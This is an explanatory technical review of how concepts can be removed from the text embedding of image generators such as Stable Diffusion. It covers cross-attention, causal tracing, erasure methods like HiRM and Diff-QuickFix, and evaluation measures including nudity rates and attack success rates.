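# Limits of removing concepts from the text embedding in image generators

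## How a text prompt shapes a generated image

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion is one widely studied family of such programs. Developers and users often want to keep certain things out of its pictures, such as nudity, a living artist's style, a particular person or a watermark. Researchers call anything recognisable of this kind a concept. One way to suppress a concept with little computation is to change only the text embedding, the list of numerical vectors into which the generator converts the prompt, and leave the network that draws the picture unchanged.

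A concept can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Semantic Surgery*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "a road", with "tree" on the list of concepts to remove, and trees appeared along the road. Checking the text could not catch this because the prompt never mentioned a tree. Xiong and colleagues attribute the trees to a link between roads and trees that the image network had learned, and they call the problem latent concept persistence. In a second pass, a vision detector spotted the trees, the method subtracted "tree" from the embedding of "a road", and the new image had no trees. This is a single illustration, so it doesn't show how often either outcome occurs. It also remains puzzling that changing the text embedding removed trees that did not come from the text.

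### From words to vectors

The repository for *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, a model published by the research group CompVis, contains a tokenizer, a text encoder, a U-Net, an autoencoder and a scheduler. The prompt passes through the tokenizer and then the text encoder before image generation starts.

The tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a start marker at the front and end-of-text markers at the end until there are 77 tokens. The prompt "A road" becomes two tokens, so the other 75 are one start marker and 74 end markers.

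The text encoder then turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. It is one of the two networks in CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The model card of a sibling checkpoint, CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, describes the encoder as fixed and pretrained, meaning that CompVis used it unchanged and the image network had to learn how to turn its vectors into images.

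Inside, the encoder is a stack of transformer blocks, each of which takes the output of the one below. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, write the output of block $l$ as

$$e_l = \mathcal{T}_l \circ \dots \circ \mathcal{T}_1(e_0),$$

where $e_0$ is the tokenized prompt. Every block contains text self-attention, a layer in which the tokens exchange information. The vector that comes out at the place of "road" therefore depends on its neighbours, and the end markers, which start out with no content, take up some of the prompt's meaning. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, showed this with the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion tends to draw glasses. They set the vector for "glasses" to zero and the glasses stayed. They went away only when Li and colleagues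 zeroed the end markers as well, which often changed other things in the picture too.

### Repeated denoising

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computing time. An autoencoder compresses pictures into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the diffusion process runs entirely on that grid. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, about a forty-eighth as many numbers as in the original.

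Generation starts from a latent $x_T$ of pure random noise. The U-Net, a network that narrows the grid in stages and then widens it again, estimates the noise in the latent, and the sampler removes part of it. With its constants gathered into $a_t$ and $b_t$, the version of one step that Tian and colleagues give is

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,\big[x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, E, t)\big] + \sigma_t\,\epsilon.$$

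Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net's noise estimate, $E$ the text embedding, $t$ the step number and $\epsilon$ fresh noise. The number $b_t$ sets how much of the estimated noise the sampler removes, $a_t$ rescales what is left, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise. All three follow a fixed schedule. Xiong and colleagues used 50 steps. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into pixels.

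The prompt enters this formula only through $E$, which is the same at every step. Everything else the picture needs must come from the random noise or from the U-Net's weights. The trainers set those weights by adding noise to captioned photographs and training the U-Net to estimate it. Learning what usually appears with a road improves that estimate, whether or not the caption mentions it. Li and colleagues explain the glasses in their example in a similar way, since many training pictures of men show glasses and the captions often leave them out.

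*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the U-Net at about 860 million parameters and the text encoder at 123 million.

### Cross-attention and the two kinds of self-attention

The U-Net reads the text embedding in its cross-attention layers, which sit at three of its levels of resolution. Let $H$ be a matrix with one row for each position in the latent, and let $E$ be the text embedding with one row for each token. With the row notation of *TRACE* (2025), the formula that Rombach and colleagues use reads

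$$Q = HW_Q,\qquad K = EW_K,\qquad V = EW_V,$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Each image position has a query (a row of $Q$), and each token has a key (a row of $K$). The product $QK^T$ contains a score for every pair of position and token. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key, keeps them in a moderate range. The softmax turns the 77 scores of each position into positive weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of the 77 value vectors, the rows of $V$. For example, if a patch in the lower middle of the frame puts most of its weight on "road", it receives mostly the value vector of "road".

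The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned parts of the image network, and each layer has its own set. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe cross-attention as the mechanism that assigns visual meaning to text tokens. This matters for the trees because the encoder's vector for "road" has no visual appearance until a value matrix converts it, and a matrix trained on photographs of roads can convert it into something with a green verge. The key and value matrices hold a small share of the network's parameters. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, count 19 million such parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4, and 340 million in the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

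Between the cross-attention layers the U-Net has image self-attention layers. The formula is the same, but queries, keys and values all come from the picture:

$$Q = HW'_Q,\qquad K = HW'_K,\qquad V = HW'_V.$$

Self-attention does not use the text embedding $E$ directly. It combines information across image positions, which helps keep distant parts of a picture consistent, and the text influences it only through what earlier cross-attention layers have added to the image features $H$. If one patch has begun to turn into foliage, self-attention can carry that information to other patches without any token for "tree".

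The literature uses "self-attention" for both text self-attention, which finishes before the first denoising step, and image self-attention, which works on the image itself. Papers that edit self-attention in the U-Net mean the image kind. Xiong and colleagues mean the text kind when they warn that self-attention can spread a concept over the whole token sequence. A concept spread this way is still in the text embedding, where a better removal method could find it.

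### Guidance and the empty prompt

Left to this procedure alone, the generator follows prompts rather loosely. Practically all use of Stable Diffusion therefore adds classifier-free guidance, a technique of Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans. At each step the U-Net makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt's embedding $E$ and one with $E_\varnothing$, the embedding of an empty prompt. The sampler combines them:

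$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, E_\varnothing, t) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, E, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, E_\varnothing, t)\big].$$

The empty-prompt branch estimates what a plausible image of any subject would look like, given the current latent. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, so guidance has no effect where the two branches agree. The guidance scale $w$, often around 7.5, multiplies this difference.

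Guidance should also strengthen things the prompt doesn't mention but the model associates with it. If "a road" makes trees more likely than an empty prompt does, the trees are part of the difference that guidance amplifies, along with the tarmac.

Many interfaces also offer a negative prompt, a box for things the user does not want. Li and colleagues explain that its text replaces the empty prompt in the second branch, so the sampler moves away from what the text describes. They found that this often disturbs the structure and style of the rest of the picture. Unlike the methods below, a negative prompt does not change $E$.

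### Two ways to take a concept out

Text-embedding removal means changing $E$ so that it no longer carries a concept, while every weight of the image network stays as it was. Most versions start from a concept vector. The method encodes the name of the concept, say "tree", to get $E_c$, and subtracts the embedding of the empty prompt:

$$\Delta = E_c - E_\varnothing.$$

The second term cancels what all prompts share, such as the start marker. What remains should be specific to trees.

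The simpler form subtracts this vector from the prompt's embedding:

$$E' = E - \rho\,\Delta.$$

The number $\rho$ measures how strongly the concept is present, from 0 to 1. Xiong and colleagues estimate it from the cosine $\alpha$ between $E$ and $\Delta$, as $\hat\rho = \text{sigmoid}((\alpha-\beta)/\gamma)$. For everyday objects they set $\beta = -0.12$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, which makes the estimate nearly binary, rising from 0.5 at $\alpha = -0.12$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = -0.06$. The method makes no change when the estimate is below 0.5.

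That rule helps explain the trees in the first road picture. "A road" evidently scored too low for "tree", so the subtraction must have been skipped and the embedding sent to the U-Net unchanged. Stable Diffusion then generated the trees it ordinarily includes with a road. In the second pass, the detector's confidence was used in place of the text score, and the subtraction worked.

The other basic form projects the concept direction out. With $E$ and $\Delta$ each written as one long vector,

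$$E' = E - \frac{\langle E, \Delta\rangle}{\|\Delta\|^2}\,\Delta.$$

The fraction measures how far $E$ already extends along $\Delta$, and the formula removes exactly that much, so that $\langle E', \Delta\rangle = 0$. It needs no estimate of $\rho$ and, unlike subtraction, can be repeated without removing the concept again. Its weakness is the choice of zero point. Under the threshold of $-0.12$ above, a prompt can count as containing an object even when its cosine with $\Delta$ is slightly negative, and a plain projection would then add some of the object. One way to avoid this is to measure from the empty prompt, using $E - E_\varnothing$ in the inner product.

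Both forms assume that a concept corresponds to a direction that other concepts do not depend on. Dai (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, shows a case where this assumption fails. The prompt asks for a yellow car and a green tree, and the concept to remove is "car". Xiong and colleagues' subtraction removes the car but also turns the tree yellow. Such harm to things that were meant to stay is called collateral damage.

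An attention edit suppresses the concept by changing the weights or activations of the image network's attention layers, without changing the text embedding. It can modify image self-attention, which a change to the text embedding affects only indirectly. However, an edit to the weights applies to every later prompt until someone undoes it.

In cross-attention, editing the text embedding can be equivalent to editing the weights, because keys and values are linear in $E$. Suppose a method projects the same direction out of every token, which amounts to multiplying $E$ by some matrix $P$. Since $(EP)W_V = E(PW_V)$, and likewise for the keys, the layer gives the same result as it would with the original embedding and edited weights. Tian and colleagues use this similarity to argue that removing a concept from the text embedding is "sufficient" to keep it out of the picture, noting that most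 edits to the U-Net already target how cross-attention processes text. They assume that the embedding dominates the content of the image, which is plausible for concepts that the prompt names. The first road picture counts against this as a general rule, since the method's check could not detect a tree in its embedding.

### Joint attention

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replace the U-Net with a transformer and drop the separate cross-attention layers. They join text and image tokens into one sequence, compute queries, keys and values for all of them, and apply a single softmax. The resulting table of weights has four blocks. Image tokens attend to text tokens, as in cross-attention, and to one another, as in image self-attention, but text tokens also attend to one another and to image tokens. The U-Net receives the same $E$ in every layer at every step, whereas in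 joint attention the text vectors change from layer to layer and take in what the picture contains so far. A concept missing from the original embedding can therefore re-enter the text vectors through the image. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) notes that recent models also often combine CLIP with T5, a language model trained only on text. The paper includes an image generated for "a bakery with no bread" that contains bread.

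### How researchers measure removal

The usual test set for nudity is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a list of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsuitable pictures. Researchers generate a picture for each prompt, then run NudeNet, which detects body parts and reports a confidence for each. Xiong and colleagues count detections with a confidence of at least 0.6, and they find 751 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. This total counts body parts, not people. Armpits, bellies and feet make up 387 of the detections, a little over half, so a method can halve its total without any effect on breasts or genitals.

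Attack success rate measures resistance to deliberate evasion. It is the share of attack prompts that bring back a removed concept. An attacker writes or computes these prompts, which often look like nonsense. A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals, while a white-box attack uses that access. Rates from different attacks are not comparable, and the prompt sets can be small. Xiong and colleagues used a black-box set of 380 prompts, so four prompts change the rate by about one percentage point.

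CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP encodes each as a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. A good removal method gives a low score for the removed concept and keeps the score high for everything else. However, a low score for the removed concept can also mean that the method has ruined the image. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 31.34 on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

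FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a vector of features, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

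Lower is better. The experiments of Gandikota and colleagues, who removed growing numbers of artists' styles by an attention edit, give a sense of the scale:

| Styles removed | CLIP score on COCO | FID |
|---|---|---|
| none | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

A difference of about one point in FID is small compared with a collapse like the one at 500 styles, and a lower FID does not necessarily mean a better generator. Xiong and colleagues compared methods for removing 100 artistic styles. *MACE* (2024), which edits cross-attention, lowered FID from the original model's 14.04 to 12.71, but the CLIP score also fell, from 31.34 to 29.51. By these measures, its images resembled real photographs more closely but matched their captions less well.

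## Where image generators store a concept

The learned link between roads and trees must sit somewhere in Stable Diffusion's weights. Researchers have looked for such links mainly with causal tracing, a technique adopted from the study of language models. They hoped that if a concept sat in one small part of the network, they could edit that part without changing the rest.

### How causal tracing works

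Causal tracing damages the text input on purpose and then looks for a single layer whose repair brings the concept back. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a prompt such as "a photo of an apple in a room", the procedure needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model generates the picture as usual, and the researchers save the output of its layers at every denoising step.
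2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word vector for "apple", and the apple disappears from the picture.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noisy word vector but overwrite the output of one layer with its saved output from the clean run, at every step.

If the apple returns in the third run, the layer counts as causal for apples. Basu and colleagues repeated this run layer by layer through the U-Net and the text encoder. They scored each layer by its indirect effect, the difference in CLIP score between the restored and the corrupted image, both compared with the original caption $c$:

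$$\text{effect} = \big|\,\text{CLIP}(x^{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\big|.$$

The second term is the same for every layer, so only the first affects their ranking. The score above which a layer counts as causal was based on human ratings of images for ten prompts per attribute. The full test used 168 captions for objects, 560 each for styles and colours, and 56 for actions.

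A layer is causal in this sense if its clean output is enough to bring the concept back. The layer's own weights may not contain the concept, because the clean output also carries what earlier layers computed. The test also doesn't show that the model needs the layer, since another layer might do the same job.

### What tracing found in U-Net models

Basu and colleagues found causal layers throughout the U-Net, most densely in the upsampling half, and the set of causal layers differed between attributes. The first image self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. For actions, one of the causal layers was a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network. For objects, restoring a residual block, a convolutional layer without attention, was enough. They say in their introduction that cross-attention layers are not causally important. Their result for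 actions contradicts this, but most of the causal layers were of other kinds.

The text encoder, by contrast, had only one causal location, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, and it was the same for all four attributes. The method may partly explain this result. The noise enters at the subject's word vector, and later layers spread the damage to other tokens, including the end markers, so repairing one position after the first layer may not be enough to undo it.

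Still, Basu and colleagues used the finding to build an edit that worked. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, changes one matrix in that first layer so that "Van Gogh" produces roughly what "painting" would have produced. The calculation takes less than a second. The same change in any of the other eleven text self-attention layers had little effect on the pictures.

When Basu and colleagues used the edit to redirect "Eiffel Tower" to "Taj Mahal", prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The edit changed what the model drew for the tower's name but left the link between "Paris" and the tower in place, as in the earlier example of the road and its trees.

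In a further experiment, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after a chosen point in the U-Net. Restoring one residual block at that point still brought the objects back, so once an object is present in the image features, the rest of the network can finish generating it without any usable text. The experiment doesn't show that the U-Net would have produced the object without the prompt, because the restored features came from a clean run in which earlier cross-attention layers had received the full prompt. The paper gives only example pictures for this experiment, with no success rate.

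In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on other models and found that not all of them have a single decisive text-encoder layer. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had one, like its predecessor. Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, did not, and only about 5% of its U-Net layers were causal. DeepFloyd, a U-Net model that uses T5 to encode prompts, had neither a decisive text layer nor a strongly causal U-Net layer. They concluded that a single decisive layer appears only when a CLIP encoder is the model's sole text encoder.

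Newer designs have largely replaced the models that both studies cover, but research on where generators store concepts continues. For example, *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) looks for concepts in generators that build a picture from coarse grids to fine ones.

### Output-value circuits

Tracing treats a layer as a unit. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) looked inside the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion. They studied the output-value circuit, which consists of the value weights $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$ that writes the result back into the image features. Together these form a single linear map, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, that doesn't change during denoising. Each layer has several such circuits, called heads, that work in parallel.

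A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits the map of each head into separate channels:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}.$$

Here $u_i$ is a direction in the text embedding, $v_i$ is a direction in the image features, and $\sigma_i$ is the gain between them. Whatever the text contains along $u_i$ appears in the picture along $v_i$, multiplied by $\sigma_i$. To find the channels for Van Gogh's style, Bae and colleagues average the token vectors of "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and of "a mountain", giving $\bar c_{\text{style}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{base}}$, and compute for each channel

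$$s_i = \sigma_i\big(\langle \bar c_{\text{style}}, u_i\rangle - \langle \bar c_{\text{base}}, u_i\rangle\big).$$

They then rank the channels of all heads by the size of $s_i$ and set the gain of the top ones to zero.

Switching off the top 15 to 20% of the channels removed the concepts tested, but switching off more than 30% could spoil the picture. Images generated with only the selected channels active showed brushwork and pattern without a scene for artistic styles, and complete human figures for nudity. Van Gogh and Monet shared some channels, so removing one painter may well affect the other.

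Switching off the top 20% of channels in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the share of I2P prompts that led to detectable nudity from 25.03% to 4.24%. On the hardest of three sets of attack prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a black-box attack, the share fell from 97.89% to 41.05%, so the attack still often succeeded. A fifth of all channels is also a large share for storing one concept.

Here again, an edit to the weights comes close to a projection of the text. Because the directions $u_i$ of one head are perpendicular to one another, zeroing a set $S$ of its channels gives

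$$\widetilde W_{OV} = \Big(I - \sum_{i\in S} u_i u_i^{T}\Big)\,W_{OV}.$$

The bracketed term is the projection. This edit gives each head its own projection, while changing the embedding applies the same change to every head's input. The keys are still computed from the original text embedding.

### A worked example

A small calculation makes the limits of a text-side change easier to see. Suppose that text embeddings and image features each have just two axes, road and tree. The token "road" is the vector $(1, 0)$, all road and no tree. From photographs, the value weights have learned that roads tend to come with trees:

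$$(1,\ 0)\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = (1,\ 0.6).$$

The output's road entry equals the token's road entry. Its tree entry equals the token's tree entry plus 0.6 times the token's road entry. An image patch that puts all its attention on "road" therefore receives a tree entry of 0.6, even though the token's own tree entry is 0.

Projecting out "tree" achieves nothing here. The token has no tree component to remove, so it stays at $(1, 0)$ and the patch still receives 0.6. Shifting the token to $(1, -0.6)$ does work:

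$$(1,\ -0.6)\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = (1,\ 0).$$

The negative tree component in the text embedding cancels the tree that the weights would have added. In the second road picture, the text had never contained a tree, so subtracting "tree" gave it a negative tree component, which is probably also why the trees disappeared.

In a real network, the cancellation is less exact. Each cross-attention layer has its own value weights. If another layer adds 0.2 of tree where this one adds 0.6, the same shift leaves that layer at $-0.4$. The shifted token also goes through the key weights, which changes how strongly each patch attends to "road".

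Then there is image self-attention. Suppose that the neighbouring patches pass on a further 0.5 of tree. After the shift, the patch has

$$0.6 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.5.$$

Someone who knew in advance that the neighbours contribute 0.5 could shift the token to $(1, -1.1)$ and reach zero. But that contribution varies with the patch, random seed and denoising step, while the altered embedding is the same for all patches and steps. At a patch where the neighbours contribute only 0.1, the larger shift overshoots to $-0.4$, which may damage something else in the picture.

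The 0.5 in the example stands for the part of the neighbours' tree that did not come through the text. For instance, a leafy texture may have formed by chance in the noise, and the U-Net's other weights then developed it. If an earlier cross-attention layer had produced the tree from the word "road", the shift would have reduced it in that layer.

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that self-attention matters in this way. They generated pictures from open prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label each picture, for instance as a man or a woman. For each layer they then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict that label from the layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes after image self-attention layers were generally more accurate than probes after cross-attention layers.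 Accurate probes only show where a choice can be read, but they also shifted the activations of two to four self-attention layers along the probes' directions. This moved the gender balance of the pictures most of the way to the target, reducing the distance from 0.564 to 0.087. They tested gender, age and race, so applying the result to stray trees is an extrapolation.

Self-attention can also help remove a concept. In *Scaling Concept with Text-Guided Diffusion Models*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) took a real photograph of a church and ran the denoising procedure backwards, with the prompt "a church", to find the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph. When they ran the procedure forwards from that noise with the prompt "a sky", the church disappeared and content that matched the surroundings filled the gap. They repeated this with 95 photographs of ten common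 kinds of object, using the object's name as the backward prompt and an empty forward prompt. An object detector no longer found the object in 80% of the results.

They hypothesise, but did not test, that the model processed the church mainly through cross-attention when turning the photograph into noise. When it generated the picture from that noise, the text contained nothing to rebuild the church from, so self-attention extended the surroundings instead. This fits the toy example, in which self-attention passes on whatever the neighbours contain, foliage in one picture and sky in another. In the remaining 20%, about 19 photographs, the object came back although the text no longer mentioned it. The starting noise had come from a photograph of that object, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often a concept would return in a picture generated from scratch.

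### Storage and control

In the example, the value weights store the link from road to tree, but a change to the text can cancel it. The neighbours' contribution is in the image features, and no fixed change to the text reliably cancels it. The place where a network stores a concept can therefore differ from the place where someone can control it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found the same gap in language models. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as "Paris is located in France", and used causal tracing to measure how much information about each fact each layer carried. Then they used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one layer's weights, to make the model give a false answer. The success of an edit had little relation to how much information tracing had found at the edited layer. The correlation was $-0.13$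 at layer 6, the usual place for such edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. For the kind most similar to tracing, the tracing results had some relation to how well the edit worked, but it was still better to ignore them and pick an early-to-middle layer. The study tested facts in a text-only model, so its figures don't carry over to image generators. In the Diff-QuickFix experiment, by contrast, the edit worked only at the traced layer. The two findings are compatible because Basu and colleagues compared layers on average, whereas Hase and colleagues checked, fact by fact, whether tracing helped in choosing the layer.

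In a 2024 follow-up, Basu and colleagues tested directly which layers of an image generator could remove a concept, rather than which layer could restore it. Their method, LocoGen, gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, two neighbouring layers might receive "a house in the style of a painting" while the others receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If Van Gogh's style disappears, those two layers control it. Two layers were enough for each attribute they tested in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Stable Diffusion XL needed three to five of its 70. Five people compared 132 pairs of images and confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of their judgements.

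So cross-attention layers that had seemed unimportant in most of the 2023 tracing worked well for controlling concepts. The two results are consistent because all text enters the U-Net through cross-attention. Swapping the text at the right layers can therefore keep a concept out of the image, even if no single layer could bring it back. In DeepFloyd, though, the controlling layers changed from prompt to prompt. For example, facts about the British monarch depended on different layers from facts about the American president.

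### The case for editing the text side

If a concept can be controlled from somewhere other than where it is stored, the text embedding may be a good place to intervene even when the image network stores the concept. Tian and colleagues claim that removal from the embedding is "sufficient". They also argue that the U-Net is complicated and runs up to 50 times per picture, so even small changes to it can have unexpected effects, and they cite earlier work in which unlearning in the text encoder gave the best robustness against attacks.

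The U-Net also reads the altered embedding at every step, so an error there recurs just as often, which weakens the argument from repetition. A text-side change still has a practical advantage, because a prompt whose embedding stays the same gives the same picture as before.

The strongest results in favour come from HiRM, a method that Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) introduced in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. It retrains part of the text encoder and leaves the image network alone. Lee and colleagues accept the 2023 finding that the first block of the CLIP encoder is decisive, and they change only the weights of that block. They define the goal at the other end of the encoder. For a prompt that contains the unwanted concept, let $h_t$ be the final vector at token position $t$, and $T$ the number of positions. One version,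 HiRM-R, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\| h_t - c\,\hat r_t \big\|^2,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is a random direction of length 1 and $c$ sets its strength. The other version, HiRM-S, replaces the random direction with a meaningful one. For "Van Gogh" this is the vector for "painting". For nudity, Lee and colleagues take the vector of a nude prompt and subtract the average difference between prompts with and without nudity.

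When Lee and colleagues pushed the first block's own output towards random directions, nudity on a part of I2P fell from 24.81% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score on everyday captions also fell, from 31.0 to 18.7. They attribute this to early layers containing basic features that many concepts share, and say that separate meanings form only later.

On UnlearnCanvas, a test with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, HiRM-S suppressed the target in 96.2% of cases for styles and for objects alike. A classifier still recognised 92.7% of the pictures in other styles and 97.8% of those of other objects. For nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lee and colleagues report these figures, among others:

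| Method | What it changes | Nudity on I2P | White-box attack success | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 17.80% | 78.17% | 31.5 |
| Diff-QuickFix | text encoder | 2.02% | 53.52% | 28.9 |
| HiRM-S | text encoder | 0.66% | 19.01% | 30.6 |
| SalUn | U-Net | 0.57% | 9.80% | 29.3 |

The I2P column can't be compared with the figures from Bae and colleagues, whose unmodified model starts at 25.03%. Within the table, HiRM-S nearly matches SalUn on ordinary prompts and does less damage to the match between pictures and captions, but SalUn resists the white-box attack better. SalUn's better resistance counts against the idea that the text encoder is always the most robust place to intervene, although several other U-Net methods in the table did worse than HiRM-S.

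The results were weaker on Flux, which encodes the prompt with both CLIP and T5. Lee and colleagues replaced only the CLIP encoder with a version modified with HiRM-R. Nudity on I2P fell from 4.49% to 3.23%, and the attack success rate on the hardest Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 88.42% to 37.89%. The unmodified T5 encoder still passes on the original prompt, which probably explains much of the remaining nudity.

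Combining the two kinds of edit worked better than either alone on those attack prompts. On Flux, attacks succeeded 41.05% of the time against ESD, which fine-tunes the image network, and 12.63% of the time once the HiRM-R encoder was added. Adding HiRM-R to EraseAnything, which also retrains the image network, lowered the rate from 29.47% to 3.16%. The rate with HiRM-R alone was 37.89%, and the combinations should not have improved on that if only the text encoder mattered.

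## When the text embedding still carries the concept

Some removals fail because the concept is still in the text embedding. The U-Net then receives the concept as input, so its appearance in the picture is not evidence that the attention layers have stored it in their weights. This can happen when a user writes a prompt telling the model to leave something out, or when someone deletes the unwanted word's vector but leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged.

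### Telling the model to forget

Language models can often follow an instruction to disregard a topic. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, tested whether image generators can do the same. Each prompt put a sentence such as "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" before a request for a picture of him. The generators still produced portraits of the artist and pictures with his brushwork. The researchers then took four measurements, using ten concepts, to find out why the instruction had so little effect.

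The first experiment tested whether an instruction to forget a concept changes the text encoder's output. It used the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the cosine similarity between each prompt and a plain description of the concept, such as "a photo of Vincent van Gogh". Adding the instruction lowered the similarity by 0.045 on average. A control prompt that repeated the concept without the instruction had about the same similarity, so most of the drop seems to come from the different wording.

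Next, they deleted words from the prompt to see which ones affected the similarity. Deleting the concept's own tokens lowered the similarity by 0.241, over five times the effect of the instruction. Deleting instruction words such as "forget" and "anything" changed it by 0.027.

In a third measurement, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested whether the small change in the text affects the picture. They generated eight images per concept and prompt type and used CLIP again to compare each image with the plain description. The average similarity fell by 0.0006. It fell for six of the ten concepts, which is close to what chance alone would give.

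Finally, they measured whether the image positions stop reading the concept tokens. If $A_s(q,i)$ is the cross-attention weight that position $q$ gives to token $i$ at step $s$, the average attention to the set $C$ of concept tokens is

$$m_C = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\sum_{i\in C}A_s(q,i),$$

where $S$ is the number of steps and $\mathcal{Q}$ the set of positions. The instruction lowered this by about 0.004. That number is hard to judge alone, since the start marker takes more than 0.9 of the attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. All other tokens share the remaining 0.1. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues judge the fall to be small even relative to the concept tokens' own share.

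The instruction tokens received some attention, so the U-Net did not simply skip them. A likely explanation is that cross-attention has no easy way to negate a concept. Every token gets a positive weight, so "forget" can reduce the contribution of "Van Gogh" only by taking weight from it or by having a value vector that points in the opposite direction. Captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so training does little to produce such a vector.

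One objection is that the prompts contradict themselves by requesting what they rule out. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion XL with prompts that avoid this contradiction, requesting an image free of anything associated with Van Gogh or Mickey Mouse. The concepts still appeared, though the evidence is a few example pictures. The researchers limit their conclusion to generators with CLIP-style encoders, and a generator that uses a language model as its encoder might respond differently.

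### Deleting the word

Deleting a word from the prompt keeps the text encoder from processing it. Blanking out the vector at the word's position after the encoder runs, as Li and colleagues did with "glasses", leaves some of the word's meaning in the embedding, because text self-attention has already copied it to other positions.

CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so each token takes in information only from the tokens before it. Yi and colleagues point out that the start marker therefore contains no information about the prompt. By the same logic, words before the unwanted one contain no information about it, but later words and all the end markers can.

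Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CE-SDWV*, show that the vectors of other tokens carry traces of a concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they added "naked" to a prompt that also contained "smile", the attention maps of "smile" and of the end markers changed. When they then removed the vector of "naked", the model still generated nudity from the other vectors. Similarly, in an example from *MACE*, the model still draws a puppy after the vector of "puppy" is replaced with that of the last end marker.

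These are single examples, but Yi and colleagues ran a larger test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For 1,000 pairs of prompts, they combined the words of one prompt with the end markers of the other. The pictures tended to match the prompt that supplied the end markers, especially in their shapes. With "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", for example, the end markers determined which object appeared, although some information from the words also came through.

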